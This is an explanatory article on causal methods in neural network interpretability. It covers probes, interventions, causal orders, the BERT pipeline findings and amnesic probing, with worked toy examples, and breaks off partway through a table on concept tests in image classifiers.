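# Finding causal order and structure inside deep neural networks: methods and their limits

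## Causal models and the classifiers inside a network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, using settings called weights that are learned from examples. Anyone with access to the program can read every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labelled, and knowing them all seldom makes clear why the network gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

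Many of the field's questions concern cause and order. For example, an image classifier may hold information about ovals in an early layer and about faces in a later one, and researchers want to know whether the later information depends on the earlier or merely appears after it. Researchers have ordered small classifiers by the layer where they succeed, ranked concepts by how necessary they are to an output, drawn graphs over internal components, and tested small causal models of whole tasks. These results differ greatly in how much they establish, and the theory of causal models offers a way to compare them.

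### Layers, activations and probes

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the computation of a standard layered network as

a(l) = σ( W(l) · a(l−1) + b(l) )

Here a(l) is the list of numbers, called activations, that layer l outputs for a given input, with one number for each unit, or neuron. The input itself is a(0). W(l) holds the layer's weights and b(l) its constant offsets. The function σ acts on each number separately; a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same after training. The equation also specifies the network's fixed computation graph. Layer l takes its input from layer l−1, so a unit can influence units in later layers but not in earlier ones.

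A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to detect a property of the input. A property that people can name, such as "oval" or "plural", is called a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through a probe for sentiment. The researcher runs texts labelled positive or negative through a language model and stores the activations of layer 12. A logistic regression then learns one weight per unit, takes the weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the text is positive. If it classifies 92% of new texts correctly, sentiment is decodable from layer 12, meaning that an outside classifier can extract it.

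No later layer uses the probe's output, so the network would behave identically without the probe. A high score may also reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. A simple probe on its layers, given 300 sentences from film reviews, still predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. Presumably the random layers preserved enough information about the words for the probe to learn sentiment itself.

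### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables and the equations that relate causes to their effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard form, in which exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, with a probability distribution over those values. The other variables are endogenous, and a deterministic function computes each one from its direct causes, called its parents. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

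Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a network small enough to write out in full:

H1 = f1(X)
H2 = f2(H1)
Y = f3(H2)

X is the input and the only exogenous variable. H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The graph is a chain, X → H1 → H2 → Y.

For example, suppose f1 doubles its input, f2 adds 1 and f3 multiplies by 3. For the input X = 1, the network computes H1 = 2, H2 = 3 and Y = 9.

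An intervention sets or alters an internal value during a run, instead of letting the network compute it. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, do(H2 = 0) replaces the equation for H2 with the constant 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Y then becomes 0, but H1 remains 2 because the equations in a causal model run only from causes to effects. If they were ordinary algebraic equations, H2 = 0 would imply that H1 = −1.

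Interventions also separate direct links from indirect ones. Setting H1 to 5 and letting everything downstream respond gives H2 = 6 and Y = 18, so H1 has a total effect on Y. If the experimenter also holds H2 at 3, Y stays at 9 whatever value H1 takes. H1 therefore has no direct effect on Y, as expected, because f3 takes only H2 as input. A researcher who did not know a network's equations would need both experiments to place the arrows correctly.

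An experimenter can fix a value or swap in a different function, such as an approximation to what a group of units computes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the replacement values that researchers use most: zero, the unit's average over a dataset, and the value it took on another input. Researchers use zeros and averages for ablation, which removes a unit, a direction or a concept from the activations. Copying a value from another run is called an interchange intervention. The choice matters because a unit may never take the value zero in normal use, whereas a copied value is one the network produced itself.

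### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association (which things vary together), intervention (what happens if someone changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

The sentiment probe is evidence of association, but it proves little about causes. If we add a unit B = 4X to the toy network, and no later equation uses B, then B still predicts the output perfectly across all inputs, since Y always equals 1.5 × B + 3. Yet setting B to any value leaves Y unchanged, because the two are related only through their shared dependence on X. A probe trained on units like B would score as well as one trained on units that the network uses.

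Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate intervention on an image network they had retrained to recognise sounds from pictures of their frequencies. The network correctly classified one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They then ran the rain recording again, but replaced the output of one module in the first block with its output for the vacuum cleaner recording. The network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed. For these two recordings, replacing the output of one module in the second or third block alone also changed the answer. The experiment does not show what information the copied activations carried.

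Joshi and colleagues give an example of a counterfactual question. A language model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". Would that same run have output "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions of this particular case from what happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction runs the model forward with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping activations performs only the action step, so most "counterfactual" claims about networks are actually weaker claims about interventions.

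This objection looks too strict for raw activations. As Asiaee points out, the toy network has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine every later value. The same is true of one pass through a language model, apart from any random choice of the next word. The prompt supplies all the background conditions, so rerunning the model with the swap shows what would have happened in that run. The objection does apply to claims about concepts. "Would the answer have been Rome if the landmark had registered as Italian?" has no answer until someone specifies which activations make up "registers as Italian", what they depend on and what should stay fixed while they change.

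Researchers often seem to describe evidence from one level in the language of a stronger one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Language models classified the claims, with some human checks, so the proportion is approximate.

### The network as its own causal model

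Like the toy equations, any neural network is also a causal model. As McGrath and colleagues put it, the compute graph is the causal graph. The inputs are the exogenous variables, the activations and outputs are the endogenous ones, and the trained weights supply the equations. The model is exact, and its order is known before any experiment, because layer 3 cannot run before layer 2. Language models have a second built-in order, since activations at a later word never feed into those at an earlier word.

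Researchers studying a neural network already know its equations, whereas a biologist studying gene regulation has to infer them from noisy measurements. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction*, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a network. Researchers can also measure and alter every internal value exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

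Intervening on individual neurons therefore reveals less than it seems to. Bleher notes that it shows a causal link from each neuron to all the neurons downstream, and so reproduces the architecture. Geiger and colleagues define one variable as a parent of another if changing the first changes the second under at least one setting of all the remaining variables. Between neighbouring layers, practically any connection with a nonzero weight passes that test, so a researcher who checks each pair of neurons and draws an arrow wherever an effect appears will mostly recover the original wiring diagram. The sizes of the effects add some information, because many connections transmit little or nothing on a given input, but they are still facts about numbered units and don't identify concepts such as ovals or plurals.

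The language model that McGrath and colleagues studied has 7 billion parameters, so its exact causal model is correct but too large to be useful to a reader. Researchers want a much smaller one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph that explains the network's computation graph while being much smaller than it. For a chatbot that declines dangerous requests, such a graph might have one variable for "the request is harmful", another for "the user is a professional" and a third for "refuse", with an equation that combines the first two into the third. A plausible graph like this is easy to invent, but it explains the network only if something inside the network behaves as the graph requires. This match is formally called causal abstraction, and it means that the small model and the network respond alike to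 matching interventions.

### Order, graph and equations

A causal order is a ranking of variables in which no variable causes one ranked before it. Several methods for networks produce an order or something close to one, so it matters how much of a causal model an order specifies.

The order H1, H2, Y permits three arrows: H1 → H2, H1 → Y and H2 → Y. Each may be present or absent independently of the others, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible graphs. The toy network corresponds to just one of these, the graph with H1 → H2 and H2 → Y. Another has no arrows at all, so the order alone does not show that any variable causes another.

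With n variables there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so each order allows 2^(n(n−1)/2) graphs (Kuipers and Moffa, 2015, *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*).

| Variables | Arrows the order permits | Graphs that fit the order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1.6 × 10^57 |

An order is still useful because it fixes the direction of every possible arrow and shrinks the search. Without one, ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 graphs without loops, by the approximate formula in Kuipers and Moffa. Knowing the order cuts that number by a factor of roughly 100,000, to tens of trillions.

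A causal order also ranks variables that have no causal connection, and which of them comes first means nothing. A graph of n variables may fit only one order, or as many as n! if it has no arrows. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (2025) therefore suggests estimating several valid orders, to avoid reading significance into the sequence of unconnected variables.

Statisticians who learn causal graphs from data treat an order as an intermediate step. Kanamori, Suzuki and Takagi (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning*. An algorithm estimates an order, draws every arrow that the order permits, and then removes the false ones by fitting each variable to its predecessors and dropping those that contribute nothing. The mathematical guarantee for this procedure requires each variable to have its own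 random noise, and the variables inside a network have none. In the toy network, Y equals both 3 × H2 and 3 × H1 + 3 on every input, so observation alone cannot show whether the arrow into Y should start at H1 or at H2. A single intervention can show this, because setting H2 to 0 makes Y drop to 0, whereas the H1 equation predicts that Y will stay at 9.

In the toy network, the wiring rules out H1 → Y because f3 does not take H1 as input. But in a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. Every layer can therefore directly affect every later layer, so at the level of whole layers the wiring rules out none of the arrows that the order permits.

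Even the correct graph doesn't determine the equations. The arrow H2 → Y is equally consistent with Y = 3 × H2, Y = −H2 and Y = H2². These equations give different predictions for almost every intervention, and they disagree about whether raising H2 raises or lowers the output. A graph shows which variables may influence which others, but only the equations give the sign and size of each influence and how several causes combine.

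### What a full causal model would need

A full causal model of some behaviour of a network would have to supply four things:

1. **Meaningful variables.** Each variable stands for something that people can name, and there is a rule for reading its value off the activations.
2. **The right direct links.** An arrow is present wherever one variable directly affects another, and absent everywhere else.
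3. **The equations.** For every variable there is a function that gives its value from the values of its parents.
4. **Correct predictions under the relevant inputs and interventions.** When someone changes a variable in the model and makes the corresponding change in the network, the two give the same result.

The raw network fully meets the last three requirements but fails the first. An accurate probe makes some progress on the first and none on the others. Even that progress is uncertain because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a label depends on the examples behind it. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a direction in the activations labeled "honesty" may just as well track formality.

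The word "relevant" in the fourth requirement matters because nobody can test every input and every intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, fitted to answer a chosen set of causal questions, so the choice of questions is part of the claim. Asiaee gives the example of a test in which the experimenter picks variables at random and swaps their values between two runs, in both the small model and the network. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests whether the small model and the network agree under mild disturbance. A probability of 0.5 disturbs them far more, and a small model that passes the first test may fail the second.

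## Ordering classifiers by the layer where they succeed

The simplest way to order concepts uses only probes, without interventions. A researcher trains a separate probe for each concept on each layer and measures each probe's accuracy on new examples. The researcher then ranks the concepts by the earliest layer where their probes succeed, so a concept whose probes succeed in layer 2 comes before one whose probes succeed only from layer 8 onwards.

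The ranking depends on what counts as success. Suppose the probes for "red" score 94%, 95%, 95% and 96% at layers 1 to 4, and those for "face" score 55%, 70%, 90% and 89%. If we assign each concept to the layer where its probe is most accurate, face (layer 3) comes before red (layer 4). If we assign it to the first layer where accuracy is above 85%, red (layer 1) comes before face (layer 3).

### Early results on images

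Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes to monitor what each layer reveals about a network's output classes, as recounted in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025). Linear probes, like the sentiment probe described earlier, use a weighted sum of the activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) extended the idea from output classes to any concept for which someone can collect example pictures. Their method, TCAV, mainly measures how sensitive an image classifier's output is to a concept such as "striped". TCAV needs a linear probe for every concept and layer, so Kim and colleagues could also compare the probes' accuracies across layers.

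Probes for simple concepts such as colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for more abstract concepts such as objects improved in higher layers. Kim and colleagues took this as confirmation of earlier findings that lower layers detect simple features such as edges, and that higher layers combine them into objects. The accuracies support only part of that account. Colour is readable before objects are, but this doesn't show that the network uses colour to recognise objects. Colour also isn't specific to the lower layers, since it stays readable in the higher ones.

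Kim and colleagues described their estimate of where each concept is learned as a lower-bound approximation. A linear probe can miss a concept that a layer holds in a more complicated form, so its accuracy is a minimum for how well the concept can be decoded from that layer. The concept may therefore be present in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first succeeds.

### BERT and the classical pipeline

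The best-known ordering of this sort concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to fill in missing words. Some older language software was a pipeline in which one program labelled nouns and verbs, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, 2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They left BERT's weights unchanged and trained probes on eight tasks.

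| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between two words, such as subject and verb |
| Entities | What a name refers to, such as a person or an organisation |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom |
| Coreference | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing |
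| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted deliberately |
| Relations | How two things in the text are related, such as cause and effect |

They measured depth in two ways. In the first, a single probe receives a blend of all the layers:

blend = γ · ( s(0)·a(0) + s(1)·a(1) + … + s(L)·a(L) )

Here a(0) holds the activations for the words before BERT has taken any context into account, and L is the number of the last layer. The mixing weights s(0) to s(L) are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts all of these along with the rest of the probe, so a large s(l) suggests that layer l was especially useful for the task. The average layer number under these weights is the centre of gravity:

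centre of gravity = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

For example, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on layers 0 to 3 give 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9.

The other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. Probe 0 receives layer 0, probe 1 receives layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last probe receives everything. Each probe gets an F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and false ones. The gain at a layer is the improvement that comes from adding it:

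gain(l) = score(l) − score(l−1)

The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its gain:

expected layer = ( 1·gain(1) + 2·gain(2) + … + L·gain(L) ) / ( gain(1) + gain(2) + … + gain(L) )

Three invented tasks show how the formula behaves.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
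| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

Task A gains 0.20 at layer 1 and 0.10 at layer 2, so its expected layer is (0.20 + 0.20) / 0.30 = 1.33. Task B gains 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 at layers 1, 2 and 3, so its expected layer is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 0.35 = 2.43. The formula correctly places A before B. But because the expected layer is an average, it can fall on a layer where the task gains nothing. Task C gains 0.15 at layer 1, nothing at layer 2 and 0.15 at layer 3, and its expected layer is 2.

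According to *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, the tasks appear in the traditional sequence: parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles, then coreference. But the two measures differ on where in the network this happens. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, because simple word statistics are enough to guess many of the answers and only the harder examples require later layers. If they are right, the expected layer depends heavily on how many easy examples a dataset contains.

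Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the layers and found that the sequence doesn't always hold. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the entity probe at first labelled "toronto" a place. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic-role probe had settled on "toronto" as the thing that someone smoked. The entity label changed from place to organisation (the sports team) over layers 3 to 7, so a supposedly later stage was complete before an earlier one. In another sentence, where "china today" is the name of an organisation, the early labels were also wrong until corrected by context, but the revisions followed the pipeline's order. Its part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, its entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the semantic-role probe began to label it as the one acting in layers 6 to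 9.

An order based on averages can hold across a dataset without holding for each sentence in it, whereas a causal order has to hold for every sentence.

### Tests of the pipeline claim

The broad pattern also appeared in Dutch. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) applied the same approach to BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and to a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. They used six Dutch datasets covering four tasks (parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference). Both models showed roughly the classic sequence, but the mixing weights always peaked earlier in the multilingual model. The layer associated with a task therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

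De Vries and colleagues also examined their 26 part-of-speech probes, one for each of the 13 layers in two models, word by word. All 26 classified the same 85% of test words correctly, so the layers could differ only on the remaining 1,720. Among these, the probes identified nouns at earlier layers than verbs, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. Even one task therefore cannot be placed at a single depth, because its parts become easier or harder to identify at different layers.

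The size of the gains matters too. In the Dutch experiments, accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% on entities and from 63.0% to 72.9% on coreference. The formula for the expected layer divides by the total gain, so a rise of about one percentage point counts as much as a rise of about ten as evidence of where a task belongs.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the pipeline claim more directly in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*. They correlated each of Tenney and colleagues' measures with the pipeline's order, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, and with eight tasks a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.44). The evidence for the order therefore comes almost entirely from the expected layer.

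Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer doesn't measure depth. If a task gains the same amount at each of 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5. If it gains almost everything at layer 1, its expected layer is near 1. A high value can therefore mean that the gains are spread out rather than late. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains depart from an even spread, and found that the size of that departure also tracks the pipeline's order closely (a correlation of −0.869). They report that the gains peak within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six. BERT might just as well process grammar and meaning side by side throughout its layers, with the gains on meaning more evenly spread.

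They also object that the formula treats layer numbers as distances, as if the step from layer 1 to 2 were as large as the step from 20 to 21. This objection seems weaker, since layer numbers do at least count steps of computation. A more practical problem is that adding a layer often lowers the score. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probe learns accidental features of its training examples. If the scores at layers 0 to 2 are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80, the gains are 0.30 and −0.10. The expected layer is then (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.5, which is earlier than layer 1, the first layer that could produce a gain.

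Niu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an earlier BERT study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), which had placed surface information in the bottom layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Across the study's ten tasks, the best layer for each task correlated moderately with that order (a rank correlation of 0.596). Without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, the correlation fell to 0.269. Some of the differences between layers are also tiny. For example, the verb tense probe's score varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

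Their own probe, GridLoc, learns which layers and words to focus on for each sentence. It again separated the surface tasks from the rest, but barely separated grammar from meaning (a rank correlation of 0.134). The layer it focused on most varied from sentence to sentence, and the amount of variation changed when they retrained the probe from a different random starting point. GridLoc is a fairly complex classifier, so some of this instability may come from the probe rather than from BERT. Both analyses support the conclusion that surface information becomes readable first, so it looks safe, but the finer ordering of grammar before meaning does not hold up in both.

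### How the choice of metric changes the order

High accuracy at a layer also doesn't show that the layer contributed anything, because it may have passed on what it received. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) therefore compares accuracy with measures of how much each layer adds to the one before.

One of their tests separated words that have their usual part of speech from words that don't. "Run" is usually a verb, for example, but it is a noun in "a long run". Recognising an unusual use requires context, so they expected it to become possible in deeper layers. For the English BERT, which has 12 layers, four measures gave these results:

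| Layer chosen for | Words with their usual tag | Words with an unusual tag |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 4 | 7 |
| Highest accuracy when the probe also receives layer 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Largest improvement on the previous layer | 2 | 1 |
| Largest improvement when the probe receives both layers | 1 | 1 |

In the same network, the usual tags come first by the top measure, the unusual tags come first by the next two, and the last measure produces a tie. The order may reverse because probes already do well on usual tags at layer 0, which leaves less to gain at later layers. The claim that a network works as a pipeline is about where most of the information appears, which can differ from where it is most readable.

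Averaged over BERT models for seven languages, the first three of the 12 layers supplied about three-quarters of the total gain in accuracy for both groups of words. High accuracy in the middle layers thus mostly reflects information that classifiers could already read in the early layers.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also trained probes to find a word's grammatical parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent. Finding the grandparent involves two steps, so it should succeed at a later layer. Judged by the layer with the highest accuracy, this held for the Czech, English and Turkish models. The German, Finnish and Hebrew models produced ties, and the Swedish one reversed the order. De Vries and colleagues had suggested that the pipeline was a general feature of BERT-like models. These results make it hard to extend that suggestion to closely related tasks.

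### Probe capacity

The order depends on the probe's capacity, which is the range of patterns it can learn. A network without randomness computes every layer from its input, so no layer can hold information about a sentence that the sentence lacked. Niu and colleagues report that Pimentel and others used this point to question whether probing makes sense. If a perfect probe existed, it could read every concept from the input, so concepts could not be ordered by depth.

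Later layers can make information easier to extract, and a small example shows what this means. Suppose the input consists of two switches, x1 and x2, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off. The concept is "exactly one switch is on". No linear probe can get all four combinations right from the switches themselves, and the best possible score is 75%. Now add a layer with two units:

h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = 1 if both switches are on, and 0 otherwise

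The weighted sum h1 − 2·h2 is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe scores 100% at layer 1. Linear probes therefore place the concept "x1 is on" before "exactly one switch is on". A probe with its own hidden layer can compute h1 and h2, so it scores 100% at layer 0. Both concepts are then readable at layer 0 and the order disappears, although the network hasn't changed.

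Simple probes avoid some of this trouble because they do less of the computation themselves, but they miss anything the network stores in a form they cannot decode. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that some researchers argue for simple probes and others for more expressive ones. Any claim that a concept is readable from a given layer therefore needs to specify the kind of probe and the amount of training data.

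Task difficulty interacts with capacity. A probe may reach a given accuracy at a later layer on a harder task because the network computes the relevant information later, or because the probe needs cleaner activations to learn the task from the available examples. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. A network with random weights, like the copy of BERT described earlier, can serve as a control.

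### What the probes detect

A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with 148 concepts such as "building", "dog" and "car". For each concept, they trained a linear probe on 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that did not. They then found 50 pictures that this probe wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures without the concept. None of the second probe's training pictures contained the concept.

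The new probes averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A "horse" probe can evidently do quite well without learning from any horses, presumably by relying on things that tend to appear with them, such as grass or fences.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the directions the two probes learned in the activations. The average similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Separate probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, scored 0.44. They concluded that ordinary probes rely heavily on such accidental associations. The similarity figure may overstate this, because the new probe was trained on mistakes selected using the ordinary probe. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence, since it comes from separate test pictures.

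They studied a single late layer and did not rank concepts by depth, but their result matters for such rankings. If the "horse" probe at an early layer responds to grass while the one at a later layer responds to horses, the accuracy curve mixes results for two different concepts. High accuracy at the early layer would then show the depth at which grass can be detected, rather than horses. Accuracy alone cannot rule this out, so a convincing order also needs evidence that the probes for each concept respond to the same thing at every layer. Testing them on pictures of horses indoors and of empty fields could help provide that evidence.

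### An attempt without trained probes

If trained probes cause the trouble, one response is to look for order directly in the activations. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) did this in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. A token is a word or part of a word, and each layer represents it as a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. They take one token at a time and test whether vectors that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be longer or shorter than the rest. They call the token an attracting magnet if those vectors tend to be longer and a repelling magnet if they tend to be shorter. They measure the magnet's strength by R², the share of the variation in length that similarity of direction accounts for.

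The study examined 100 English paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models (Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B). In the early layers, function words such as "the" and "and" were usually repelling magnets. The correlation between a token's magnetism and whether it was a function word or a content word reached 0.8, then declined in deeper layers. This shows that the layers differ systematically, and the method uses no probe that could have learned the distinction itself. But the pattern might reflect word frequency rather than grammar, since function words are also among the most common words in English.

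Liu and colleagues then intervened by replacing the strongest magnets with zeros in versions of BERT trained for particular tasks. Removing repelling magnets at layer 1 cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91.5% to 6.8%, while removing the same number of random tokens lowered it to 74.0%. On sentiment, which they treat as a task about meaning, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 61.1%, compared with 77.9% for random tokens. At layer 12, removing attracting magnets lowered sentiment accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 90.4% for random tokens, and had little effect on part-of-speech accuracy.

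These are real interventions, and the difference between early and late layers is large. But the two tasks differ in more than grammar and meaning. The model has to label every word for parts of speech but only the whole text for sentiment, so removing words early should harm the part-of-speech labelling more. It is also hard to explain why accuracy on parts of speech was 94.9% after the removals at layers 10 and 11, when the figure reported for the intact model was 91.5%. The removals cover only one task about grammar and one about meaning, in BERT alone. They make an early role for grammar in BERT more plausible, but don't restore support for the detailed sequence from parts of speech to coreference.

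### Readable and used

When a probe first succeeds at layer 5, that kind of probe can read something correlated with the concept there. Later layers may not use that information, as with unit B in the toy network. Tenney and colleagues caution that, in their own work too, observing a pattern does not reveal how the network uses it.

Suppose probes can first detect "oval" at layer 2 and "face" at layer 5. The network may compute faces partly from ovals. It may instead compute both separately from edges, in which case removing the oval information would not affect face detection. Or the oval information may be a by-product that nothing uses. All three possibilities produce the same probe accuracies.

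The oval probe may succeed at an earlier layer than the face probe even if what it detects depends on information about faces. Layer 5 cannot influence layer 2, but layer 1 may already contain information about faces in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as with the two switches, and this information may contribute to what the oval probe detects at layer 2. In that case, the concept starts to have effects at an earlier layer than the one where a linear probe can first read it.

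The "toronto" sentence raises the same issue. The semantic role settled before the entity label changed, but this order does not show that the role caused the change. The label might have changed to a team because someone had "smoked" Toronto, or both the role and the label might equally have followed from the word "playoffs". To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to alter the role information, leave the rest of the sentence's activations unchanged, and see whether the entity label still changed. Amnesic probing, which removes a concept from the activations and measures the effect on the output, applies the same principle.

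## Testing whether a concept detected early is used later

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed amnesic probing to test whether a language model uses the concepts that probes can read from its activations.

### Removing a concept step by step

The weights of a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept form a list, w, which is a direction in the space of activations. The probe's weighted sum, w·a, measures how far the activations a lie along that direction. Subtracting that part removes what the probe reads:

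a′ = a − ( w·a / w·w ) · w

For example, if a = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w·a = 4 and w·w = 2, so a′ = (3, 1) − (4/2)·(1, 1) = (1, −1). The weighted sum w·a′ is 0. This operation, called a projection, makes the weighted sum 0 for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer.

The whole test has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on one layer's activations.
2. Project out the direction the probe uses. A probe for a concept with 12 possible labels has 12 directions, and all of them go.
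3. Train a new probe on what remains, since other directions may carry the same information. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the commonest label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its output.
5. Go back to the original activations, remove the same number of random directions and compare.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The last step matters because almost any change to the activations does some harm, so only harm beyond that of a random removal is evidence that the network uses the concept.

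As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels for the removed concept and retrained its final stage. If performance recovers, losing the labels is enough to explain the drop in performance. If it doesn't, the removal also erased something else.

### A network that does not need what the probe finds

The two switches from the earlier example, x1 and x2, show how a readable concept can go unused. The network has to report whether exactly one switch is on, a function known as XOR. Its only hidden layer has four units: a copy of x1, a copy of x2, and

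s = x1 + x2
r = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so r is 1 when both switches are on and 0 otherwise. The output is s − 2r.

As before, linear probes place x1 ahead of XOR, because only x1 is fully readable from the inputs.

Setting the hidden layer's copies of x1 and x2 to zero leaves only s and r as inputs to a new probe for x1. x1 is off when s = 0 and on when s = 2, but the probe does no better than chance when s = 1, so its accuracy falls to 75%. The output does not change for any input, because it was never computed from the copies.

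The probe still beats 50% because s tends to be higher when x1 is on. A researcher could remove that trace too. The average of (s, r) is (0.5, 0) when x1 is off and (1.5, 0.5) when it is on. Projecting out the difference, (1, 0.5), gives these values:

| x1 | x2 | s, r before | s, r after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.2, −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
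| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.2, −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

No classifier can now do better than 50% on x1, yet the output is still always right. x1 is a cause of the output, since flipping it always changes the answer. But by the hidden layer, the network has already combined x1 with x2, and the output depends only on the combination. If removing a concept at one layer has no effect, later layers don't need it from that layer, but earlier layers may already have used it.

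### Composite concepts in image classifiers

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked for this kind of dependence in image networks. They started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts must be, in which a concept such as "grey car" is made of simpler ones, and concepts help cause what a thinker does.

Their synthetic images fell into 18 classes built from eight atomic concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical, ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval, polygon) and two strokes (clean, fuzzy). Each class had a made-up name. A "dax" had clean ovals in a horizontal layout, and a "blick" had clean rectangles in the same layout. There were 1,000 training images per class.

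Lovering and Pavlick used five encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of activations. Three were pretrained. One was a residual network trained on the ImageNet photographs, and the other two were a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained on images and their captions. The remaining two encoders, a residual network and a small convolutional network, were trained from scratch on the 18 classes. Lovering and Pavlick trained linear classifiers on each encoder's output, some to name the class and others to detect the atomic concepts. They used INLP to remove concepts from that output.

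| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change one concept in an image, such as the shape, and keep everything else the same | The classifier named the right class about 98% of the time |
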